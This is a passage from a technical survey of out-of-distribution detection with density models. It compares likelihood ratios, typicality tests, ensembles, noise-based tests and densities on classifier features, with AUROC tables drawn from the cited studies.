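| MNIST | FashionMNIST | Glow | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | Residual flow | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 |

With Glow, the background ratio turned an almost perfect detector of CIFAR-10 into an inverted one, which ranked outliers as more normal than inliers. It did the same to FashionMNIST with the residual flow. The failure does not occur for every model, but users cannot tell from the training data when it will. Kim and Yoon kept the settings fixed, so a tuned background model might do better, but tuning requires some examples of outliers.

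The one-dimensional example shows how a correction can cause this. The reference with variance 0.1 fixed the ranking of the narrow outliers. If the outliers instead have variance 4, and so are more spread out than the training data, likelihood alone ranks them correctly, on average 1.5 nats below the training data. The ratio puts them on average 13.5 nats above it, because the narrow reference assigns distant points even lower density than the model does.

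A broad reference can avoid the problem if it includes images like the outliers. Using a Glow trained on broad data as the reference, Schirrmeister and colleagues reached 1.000 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, whose photographs come from the same collection as the reference's training images. Such a reference is close to the ideal one in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but a user who cannot anticipate the outliers cannot be sure of having one.

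### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon's own method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), changes the input instead of the score. It builds on their finding that faint noise lowers the likelihood of house-number images. SPEM cannot add noise only to outliers, because they have not yet been identified, so it adds more noise to inputs that look less like the training data.

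To measure familiarity, Kim and Yoon use a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. They clip unusually large values in its features and store the clipped features for every training image. For a new image, they find the highest cosine similarity λ between its features and any stored ones. They then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) to the image and use the flow's likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

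With a residual flow, SPEM raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 0.635 to 0.983 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the ratio and compression scores can fail, the AUROC stayed high, at just under 1.000.

But Kim and Yoon also tested a variant in which the flow receives only Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 0.1(1 − λ), instead of the image. The variant scored 0.994 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.988 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, slightly better than SPEM.

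They take this as evidence that a flow ranks its inputs by entropy rather than by what an image shows. For outlier detection, it means that the pretrained features are what separate outliers from other inputs, because the flow receives no information about the image except the amount of noise. With thousands of independent noise values, the log-likelihood depends almost entirely on that amount, and the flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood. Ranking inputs by likelihood is therefore an indirect way of ranking them by λ.

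The similarity λ alone did at least as well as the noise-only variant on all ten pairs of datasets. It also matched or beat SPEM on nine, and SPEM won the tenth by 0.0003. Kim and Yoon say they do not claim that SPEM surpasses similarity alone. With the same flow, SPEM's AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST ranged from 0.862 to 0.964 depending on the feature network.

One experiment tested whether the flow can add anything by replacing the real similarities with random numbers that were only slightly higher for training data than for outliers. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, these numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.759 and SPEM raised it to 0.816, so the flow did contribute when the similarities were poor. However, the flow's plain likelihood, without any added noise, scores 0.997 on the same pair.

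## Typicality tests, ensembles and combined statistics

Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections change the score but still reject inputs at only one end of its range. The typicality test uses the plain likelihood and rejects inputs for which it is unusually high or unusually low. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 can then reject images of house numbers because their likelihood is too high.

### The typicality test

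Nalisnick and colleagues set out the test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It takes a batch of M inputs that share one source and compares their average negative log-likelihood with the model's entropy:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training set, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M inputs, with replacement, from held-out data of the same kind (a procedure known as the bootstrap).
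3. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average negative log-likelihood and the entropy estimate.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these differences.
5. Reject a new batch if its own difference exceeds the threshold.

The threshold needs held-out data because a model usually fits its training inputs a little better than new ones. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried estimating the entropy from the model's own samples. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, that version never rejected batches of 25 NotMNIST letters, which the version above always rejected.

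The table shows the share of outlier batches that the test rejected. On each model's own test images, it rejected at most 2%.

| Glow trained on | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

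Larger batches help because the standard deviation of an average over M inputs is proportional to 1/√M. Suppose the log-likelihoods of inliers and outliers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the outliers' mean is one standard deviation higher than the inliers'. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test rejects 6% of single outliers, 12% of pairs, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25.

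An ordinary t-test on the log-likelihoods did about as well, rejecting 44% of SVHN pairs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pooling inputs and checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, and less from the method for setting the threshold.

Increasing the batch size does not help the typicality test if the outliers' average likelihood matches the training average. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST almost the same distribution of likelihoods as its own data, and the test rejected only 1% of NotMNIST batches even with batches of 25 images. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of new CelebA images, so no threshold on the distance from the training average can reject the CIFAR-10 set and accept the new CelebA set.

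CIFAR-100 is also hard to detect. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches at M = 150. The paper attributes this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but it is not a subset. The similar textures of the two datasets are a more likely reason.

### Why a single outlier can pass

For a single input, the score is |−log p(x) − H|, where H is the entropy estimate. An input whose log-likelihood equals the training average scores zero, the most typical score possible, regardless of its content. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian example, a vector of all ones has a squared length of 3,072, the average for a random sample. It therefore passes the test with a score of zero, although no random sample would consist of 3,072 identical values.

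Typicality scores can even be inverted, because in-distribution photographs vary widely in likelihood, and outliers whose likelihoods cluster near the middle of that range look more typical than the photographs do. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, found this with a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which gave an AUROC of 0.421 with CelebA faces as the outliers. When they mixed CIFAR-10 with SVHN, the images with the most anomalous typicality scores were mostly CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

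Measuring typicality in a flow's latent space doesn't reliably detect outliers. Choi and colleagues scored images by the distance of their latent vectors from the shell of radius 55.4 where Gaussian samples lie. Their Glow model put CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images at average radii between 42 and 54, so even CIFAR-10 images, the kind it was trained on, were on average closer to the origin than the shell. The AUROC was 0.744 for detecting SVHN but only 0.229 for CelebA.

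### Disagreement between models

Ensemble methods treat an outlier's high likelihood as a possible accident of training. Where there are plenty of training data, separately trained models should agree on the density. Elsewhere the density depends more on each model's random starting weights, so the models should disagree. Choi and colleagues measured this with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

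WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

WAIC is the mean log-likelihood across an ensemble of models minus its variance, and a low value suggests an outlier. With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.000 for SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 for CelebA.

Choi and colleagues wrote that WAIC "shouldn't work". When they fitted an ensemble to Gaussian data, WAIC was highest at the centre, just as likelihood is, so it did not indicate whether a point was in the typical set. They suggested that the likelihoods of house-number images might be very sensitive to how each Glow model was initialised and built.

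The formula makes WAIC sensitive to quite small disagreements between models. In the 2018 experiments, Glow's average log-likelihood was 2,289 nats higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 test images. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers would cancel that gap, because 48² is about 2,300. That is only about 0.02 bits per dimension, so minor differences in training could decide whether WAIC works. The result also depends on the units. In bits per dimension, the variance term would be about 0.0005 against a gap of 1.075, and WAIC would rank images almost exactly as the mean likelihood does.

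Later attempts did not reproduce the gain. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, the WAIC scores of SVHN overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or exceeded them, and neither the choice of optimiser nor early stopping explained the difference from the original result. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.143 for SVHN with five Glow models. Alexander Alemi co-wrote both that paper and the original WAIC paper.

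Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.332 with five continuous flows trained by flow matching, a newer method. Their models disagreed about as much on CIFAR-10 as on SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues suggest that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow does, but this cannot explain the failures with Glow itself.

### Several statistics for each input

An outlier's latent term and volume term under a flow can both be unusual and still add up to an ordinary log-likelihood. Morningstar and colleagues' density of states estimation (DoSE) therefore evaluates the terms separately. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of some quantity.

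For a Glow model, DoSE computes the log-likelihood, the latent term and the volume term of every training image, then fits a one-dimensional density to each of the three quantities. A new image's score is the sum of the log-densities of its three values, and a low score suggests an outlier. The threshold is set using held-out images.

Suppose a Glow trained on faces receives a photograph of a truck. The figures below are invented, in nats.

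| Statistic | Training faces, mean | Standard deviation | Truck | Standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent term | −4,300 | 100 | −4,700 | −4 |
| Volume term | 15,000 | 200 | 15,400 | +2 |
| Log-likelihood | 10,700 | 224 | 10,700 | 0 |

The truck's likelihood is in the middle of the faces' likelihoods, and its typicality score is zero. If each statistic is normally distributed, its log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance in the last column. Without the constants, the truck scores −8 − 2 − 0 = −10, while the average face scores −1.5. If the latent and volume terms vary independently, only about 0.2% of faces score as low as the truck, so a threshold that rejects 1% of faces also rejects the truck.

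For a Glow trained on CelebA, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.404 for likelihood, 0.634 for single-input typicality and 0.861 for DoSE. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, DoSE reached 0.973 on SVHN, compared with 0.870 for typicality, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.569.

Adding separate log-densities flags rare values more readily than rare combinations. Two values that are each common but rarely occur together lower the score only if another statistic, such as their total, becomes unusual. Morningstar and colleagues also tried a one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around the training values of all three statistics jointly. It raised the AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 to 0.949.

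Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, combine typicality with Rao's score statistic:

S(x) = gᵀ I⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's parameters, and I is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how g varies over ordinary data. The statistic measures how strongly an input would change the parameters if training continued on it. The gradient-norm score for joint energy-based models instead uses the gradient with respect to the input. The full matrix I is too large to invert for a deep network, so Bergamin and colleagues replace it with a diagonal matrix or the identity.

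The two statistics complement each other, as pairs of inputs to a Gaussian model show. If the mean is the only parameter, the score statistic is the squared length of the sum of the inputs. Two copies of one typical vector have an average likelihood, so the typicality test does not flag them, but the score statistic does because their sum has twice the expected squared length. Only the typicality test flags a vector paired with its negative, each twice the normal length, because the two sum to zero.

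To put the statistics on one scale, Bergamin and colleagues turn each into a p-value, the share of held-out inputs with a value at least as large. They then apply Fisher's method:

X² = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the input is ordinary and the statistics are independent, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. Two p-values of 0.06, neither significant at the 5% level, then combine to 0.024. But if both statistics measured the same thing, the correct combined p-value would still be 0.06. Independence is doubtful here because both statistics are computed from the same model and input. The paper also tests a way of combining p-values that is better suited to dependent statistics.

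Bergamin and colleagues found the combination more accurate overall than either test alone. Unlike DoSE, the combination uses the fact that large values of both statistics point towards an outlier, but it cannot use statistics that lack such a direction.

### Structure in residuals and noise

The vector of ones is easy to recognise as an outlier from its pattern rather than its length. In 2020, Wang and colleagues built a test that looks for such patterns. They subtract an autoregressive model's prediction from each pixel value and divide the difference by its usual standard deviation. If the model is exact, these residuals are uncorrelated (white noise) for training data. Outliers tend to leave visible structure in them, such as the outline of a face.

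The test adds up the squared correlations between residuals l places apart and multiplies the sum by the number of values d:

Q = d Σ ρ_l²

For white noise, each separation l adds about 1 to Q. With 3,072 values, a correlation of only 0.2 at one separation adds 123. For images, Wang and colleagues include only separations that correspond to vertical neighbours, since the others add mostly noise.

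A typicality test cannot detect an outlier whose first two residuals lie on a circle of radius √2 around the origin and whose remaining residuals repeat those two in order. The sum of squares equals the value expected for an ordinary input, but each residual equals the one two places before it, so the autocorrelation statistic Q is very large.

With a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.16 for likelihood, 0.69 for a two-sided likelihood test and 0.83 for the residual test. With a simple linear model, it was 0.02 for likelihood and 0.95 for the residual test. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard image pairs differ mostly in low-level detail. On CIFAR-100 images from classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10, the residual test reached only 0.58 with PixelCNN++ and 0.60 with the linear model. Applying the linear model to what a VAE had failed to reconstruct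 raised the linear model's score to 0.84.

Bomatter and colleagues look for structure in a flow's latent noise. A continuous flow turns each image back into 3,072 noise values, which should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A single image therefore provides enough values for a statistical test. They use two measures:

- **The Anderson–Darling statistic** compares the sorted noise values with the normal distribution. It detects a wrong mean, spread or shape, and would reject the vector of ones.
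- **Spectral variation** is the standard deviation of the power at different frequencies, divided by the mean power. White noise gives a ratio of about 1, while repeating patterns give a higher one.

They convert each measure to its quantile among held-out images and use the larger of the two quantiles as the score. The next table compares AUROCs for flow-matching models.

| Trained on | Outliers | Likelihood | WAIC | Typicality | DoSE | Noise test |
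|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

DoSE's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA falls from 0.976 with Glow to 0.432 here, so a score that works with one density model may fail with another.

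The noise test also had the highest average AUROC across 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images: 0.85, against 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality. Its weakest result was 0.60 on changes in contrast, where DoSE reached 0.70. Its main known fault is that large patches of plain background stay visible in the noise, even for CIFAR-10 photographs, and cause false alarms.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates implies that a flow could still map an individual outlier to ordinary noise, so the case for the noise test rests on its results.

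Held-out data can calibrate any single-input test to a chosen false-alarm rate. Bomatter and colleagues prove a loose bound on the calibration error. With 5,000 held-out images and 95% confidence, the bound allows a false-alarm rate up to about 15 percentage points above the target, although the measured rates were close to the target.

Calibration does not show how many outliers a test misses, or how likely a flagged input is to be an outlier. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a test that detects 90% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 90 outliers and 99 ordinary inputs.

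### Brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested these scores on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. They trained a flow and a separate classifier on two-second segments from a hospital dataset of more than 2,300 people. The classifier labeled each recording as normal or abnormal. To make outliers, they altered test recordings in five ways that could happen by mistake, such as using the wrong sampling rate or swapping channels, and made three versions of each alteration.

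The mean AUROC over the 15 conditions was 0.90 for the noise test, 0.71 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.52 for both plain likelihood and the classifier's confidence. Removing frequencies above 15 Hz made the recordings smoother and produced a severe inversion, with an AUROC of 0.016 for likelihood, which typicality corrected to 0.975. The noise test scored lowest, at 0.604, on a mild filter that removed frequencies below 2 Hz.

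Bomatter and Gouk also measured whether rejecting inputs made the classifier's answers more reliable. The table uses a mixture of original recordings and copies with the wrong sampling rate.

| Rule for rejecting inputs | Inputs accepted | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.5% |
| Low classifier confidence | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Noise test | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 43.7% | 84.1% |

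On the original recordings, the noise test rejected 1.5% of inputs, near its target of 1%, and hardly changed the accuracy. Rejecting inputs with low confidence raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%. Low confidence identified hard cases of a familiar kind and the noise test identified unfamiliar recordings, which supports using a density model alongside a classifier. The same researchers helped develop the noise test, and it may work better on artificial changes to a signal than on, say, a new group of patients.

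### Batch tests with probabilistic circuits

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test batches for out-of-distribution inputs using many likelihoods per input. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over many variables from simple ones by repeatedly multiplying and mixing them. Each node in the circuit gives the probability of some subset of the variables. The test averages these node probabilities over a batch and measures how far the averages are from their expected values. The expected values and the threshold come from the circuit, so the test needs no held-out data.

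Bhumika K and colleagues used five tabular datasets. They trained each circuit on one class and treated the other classes as outliers, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Batch size | Outlier batches rejected, circuit test | Outlier batches rejected, typicality | False alarms, circuit test | False alarms, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 72% | 35% | 7% | 5% |
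| 100 | 99% | 61% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85% | 18% | 75% |

For single inputs, the circuit test did no better than chance. The comparison at larger batch sizes is also somewhat unfair to the typicality test, because its entropy estimate used only as many model samples as there were inputs in the batch. The circuit test's result for batches of ten is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 37% for what appears to be the same choice of nodes.

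False alarms rise with batch size because no model fits its data perfectly, and larger batches make the mismatch easier to detect. On full-size MNIST digits, the circuit test rejected 82% of ordinary batches of 1,000. A rejection therefore shows that the batch differs from the model's distribution, but the batch may still come from the training distribution.

Batch tests suit a stream of data whose source may change as a whole, such as a hospital's recordings after it replaces its equipment. They cannot identify which inputs in a batch are outliers, and they can miss a few outliers among many ordinary inputs. In the earlier example, where outliers are one standard deviation too likely, a single outlier in a batch of 100 moves the average by 0.01 standard deviations, while chance typically moves it by 0.1. A hybrid model that has to accept or reject each input separately therefore needs a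 single-input test.

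## Mixture models and densities on learned features beside a classifier

The simplest hybrid uses a separate classifier and density model, and the density model's output overrides the classifier's when an input appears unlike the training data. Bishop's rule does this with a sharp threshold. A gradual version needs a second density for outliers, and there is a proof about how it behaves far from the training data.

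### A second mixture for everything else

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, assume that every input x comes either from the training distribution or from somewhere else. The probability of class y given x is then an average of its probabilities in the two cases, weighted by the chance that x came from each source.

For an ordinary input, the class probability p(y|x, i) is the usual softmax output. An outlier has no correct class, so they set p(y|x, o) to 1/M, where M is the number of classes. Working out the two weights with Bayes' theorem, and writing λ for the ratio of outliers to ordinary inputs, gives

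p(y|x) = [p(y|x, i) p(x|i) + (λ/M) p(x|o)] / [p(x|i) + λ p(x|o)]

The training density p(x|i) and the outlier density p(x|o) are both Gaussian mixtures. The formula returns the classifier's probabilities where the training density dominates and 1/M for every class where the outlier density dominates. It moves all the class probabilities towards 1/M by the same proportion, so the most probable class stays the same and only the confidence changes.

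In the earlier example of two classes centred on 1 and −1, suppose outliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 and are as common as ordinary inputs (λ = 1).

| x | Classifier's probability of A | Training density | Outlier density | Combined probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.226 | 0.078 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.027 | 0.067 | 0.644 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.011 | 0.500 |

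The choice of λ matters mostly near the data. With one outlier per hundred ordinary inputs, the combined probability rises to 0.879 at x = 1 and 0.986 at x = 3, but at x = 10 it is still 0.500.

Meinke and Hein prove that the same thing happens with any classifier, including a ReLU network whose own confidence would tend to 1. Their proof starts from the bound

p(y|x) ≤ (1/M) [1 + ((M − 1)/λ) · p(x|i)/p(x|o)]

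At a large distance r from the data, a Gaussian of width σ falls off like exp(−r²/2σ²). If every outlier component is wider than every training component, the ratio p(x|i)/p(x|o) tends to zero and every class probability tends to 1/M. If the outliers in the example instead had a standard deviation of 0.5, the training density at x = 10 would be about 10⁶⁸ times the outlier density, and the classifier would remain overconfident. Meinke and Hein therefore reset the widths after each training step so that every outlier component is at least twice as wide as the widest training component.

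A Gaussian mixture on pixels models photographs poorly, and its samples would not look like photographs. But the proof depends only on how fast the two densities fall off, which their widths determine. Flows and VAEs model images much better, although nobody has comparable control over their likelihoods far from the data.

### Near the data

The theorem does not protect against outliers close to the training images. Suppose each mixture is a single round Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, both have the same centre, and the outlier Gaussian is twice as wide. At the centre, the training density is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, times the outlier density. The hybrid then relies on the classifier for every image up to 1.36 times as far from the centre as a typical training image, including a blank image at the centre.

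Smooth images tend to fall inside this region. Meinke and Hein measure distance relative to the covariance of the training data, which gives extra weight to directions in which photographs vary little. Those directions mostly represent fine detail, which smooth images have little of. For much the same reason, the single Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 gave house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs.

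In the experiments, each mixture had 100 components. The outlier mixture and the classifier were also trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, which represented outliers of every kind. The fairest comparison is therefore with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give uniform predictions on the same images and has no density model.

| Measure | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Mixture hybrid |
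|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Test error, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.9% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.788 | 0.935 | 0.942 |
| AUROC, FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against worst-case noise | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

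On natural outliers, the mixtures add little to outlier exposure alone. When the mixtures wrongly favour the training density, the training loss still pushes the classifier towards uniform predictions on the outlier images, which probably explains most of the success on SVHN.

The last row shows the benefit of the density model. Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the data, and Meinke and Hein derive a second bound that limits the confidence throughout a ball around a given image. They took 200 images of random noise and computed the largest ball around each in which the hybrid's confidence provably stays below 11% for ten classes. None of the balls contained a training or test image. They then searched each ball for the image that made each detector most confident. For the ordinary classifier and outlier exposure, the search found an image in every ball with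 higher confidence than the median CIFAR-10 photograph.

The guarantee also lowers the hybrid's confidence on some in-distribution inputs. Its confidence fell below 11% on 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so it treated about 5% of them as almost certainly out-of-distribution. This did not happen on MNIST or FashionMNIST.

### Flows on embeddings

If pixel detail misleads density models, one can fit them to something that contains less of it. Each layer of a trained network represents an image as a vector of features, also called an embedding, and the last of these vectors mostly reflects what the network needs for its task. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a RealNVP to 1,792 features per image from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The table compares the AUROCs of this RealNVP with those of one trained on pixels.

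| Trained on | Outliers | Pixels | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The inversions disappear. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that lower dimension is unlikely to be the reason, because the embeddings have more than half as many values as the images. But 0.733 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is well below the 0.958 that Meinke and Hein's ordinary classifier reached using only its confidence.

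Features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 work better on this pair. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) fitted a flow to such features and reached 0.961 on SVHN, against 0.886 for the same classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-100, both methods scored 0.859. With a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, the flow scored 0.982 on close-up photographs of textures, against 0.805 for confidence, but it did worse than confidence on three sets of ordinary photographs (plants and animals, scenes, and places). The flow was good at detecting images that look nothing like the training data, but mediocre at detecting unfamiliar objects in pictures that otherwise resemble it.

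A density on features depends on the choice of coordinates, as a density on pixels does. Cook and colleagues first scaled every feature vector to length 1. A classifier tends to produce long vectors for images that are easy to classify, so without the scaling, a perfect picture of a cat could get a low density just because its vector was unusually long.

They also stopped training after a single pass through the data. In one run, the AUROC for SVHN fell from 0.961 after the first pass to 0.844 after the thousandth, while the likelihoods of both the house numbers and the photographs rose. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain most of the decline, because the AUROC peaked long before the likelihood of held-out photographs began to fall.

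### One Gaussian per class

A flow may be more than the task requires. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use the simplest density that knows about the classes:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, with some constraints on its layers that the discussion of feature collapse below explains.
2. Run the training images through it once, and compute the mean and covariance of the features z for each class.
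3. For a new image, compute the density q(z) = Σ_y q(y) N(z; μ_y, Σ_y), where q(y) is the share of class y in the training set.
4. If the density is low, distrust the classifier. If it is high, use the softmax probabilities, whose entropy indicates whether the image is ambiguous.

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the density reached an AUROC of 0.979 on SVHN and 0.913 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.944 and 0.894 for the entropy of an ordinary classifier's softmax output. An ensemble of five classifiers, which takes five times the computation, scored 0.977 and 0.921. Classification accuracy was 96.0% with or without the method.

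Detection was much weaker on a harder test, with ImageNet as the training data and ImageNet-O as the outliers. The density from a ResNet-50 scored 0.594, which is better than the 0.507 from softmax entropy but still too low for a usable detector.

The class Gaussians could also serve as the classifier, since Bayes' theorem turns them into p(y|z). Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because the parameters that best describe where the features lie are not, in general, the ones that give the most accurate class probabilities. In a synthetic example with three classes and 4% wrong labels, the fitted mixture predicted one class with certainty at a point that the label noise had made ambiguous.

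Another of their experiments gives a practical reason to keep both scores. A classifier started with 20 labelled digits and selected more for labelling from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. It reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels when it selected the digits with the lowest feature density, but its accuracy peaked at 50% when it selected those with the highest softmax entropy, because it wasted labels on ambiguous digits.

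A method can detect outliers well and still be a poor guide to the classifier's errors. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) compared several methods of this family on increasingly corrupted images. The methods detected outliers well, but their uncertainty tracked the fall in accuracy poorly.

### Diffusion models on encoder features

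Ding and colleagues asked whether likelihood works as an outlier score once both the features and the density model are good enough. They trained a diffusion model on features that large pre-trained encoders extracted from ImageNet photographs, then computed the likelihood the same way as for pixels. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card. The outliers came from four datasets, including ImageNet-O and a set of texture images.

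The next table gives the average AUROC over the four sets, alongside the average for a much simpler score, the distance from an image's features to its nearest neighbours among the training images. MAE, DINO and DINOv2 were trained without labels, and the other encoders were trained to classify.

| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 |
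| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| ResNet50d | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| BiT | 0.817 | 0.852 |

With ViT features, the likelihood, which many researchers had given up on as an outlier score, was the best of the scores that need no labels. A version conditioned on the predicted class reached 0.964, compared with 0.962 for the best competitor that uses labels.

The encoder nevertheless affects the result far more than the density model does. Changing the encoder moves the likelihood's AUROC by up to 0.31, while replacing the likelihood with nearest neighbours changes AUROC by at most 0.07. ViT was also a favourable case for the likelihood, because nearest neighbours did better on all five other label-trained encoders in the study. The comparison may have favoured nearest neighbours, however, because Ding and colleagues tuned the number of neighbours but used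 one setting of the diffusion model throughout.

Inversion can return even with learned features. On features from MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, the likelihood's AUROC for photographs of plants and animals was 0.414, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Nearest neighbours scored 0.480 on the same features, so the problem lies mainly in the features.

The same pattern appeared in a medical test, where healthy tissue was the training data and tumours were the outliers. The likelihood scored 0.894 with an encoder trained on microscope slides and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. An encoder's training data may also include images like the outliers. The label-trained encoders were trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, while only 1,000 classes counted as in-distribution, so their training data probably included some of the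 kinds of content treated as unseen.

Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models that fit DINOv2 features better also detected outliers better. Cook and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained their flow for longer. The two experiments used different encoders, density models and outliers, so neither settles whether a density model that fits features better is generally a better detector.

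In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) fitted the same kind of density to the features of three encoders, with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The last column uses CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise and other damage.

| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
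| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

Each encoder misses something that another detects. Bhuyan therefore uses held-out photographs to turn each likelihood into a p-value, and takes the smallest as the score. The combination reached at least 0.94 on all three sets and on a fourth set of textures. He also proves that it flags at least as many outliers as any single encoder at the same cut-off. This guarantee is limited because three independent tests raise more false alarms than one, so the cut-off for each must drop to about 1.7% to keep false alarms at 5%.

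No single score suits all features, either. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best detectors changed with the network and with how far the outliers were from the training data. They could predict a shortlist of good detectors from eight measurements of the training features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. The shortlists closed 55–80% of the gap between the strongest single detector used throughout and the best available detector in each case, but this figure assumes that the user picks the best detector on each shortlist.

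### Feature collapse

A density on features cannot separate two inputs that have the same features, however well it fits. Suppose each input is two numbers and the classes differ only in the first. A classifier can then reach full accuracy using the first number as its only feature. The outlier (1, 50) has the same feature as the training input (1, 0), so it gets the same density and the same confident prediction. This is called feature collapse, and it is a problem for a hybrid because the density model fails on exactly the inputs that the classifier cannot distinguish from familiar ones.

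van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, produced it in a small network trained to separate two clusters of points on a plane. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of one of the classes.

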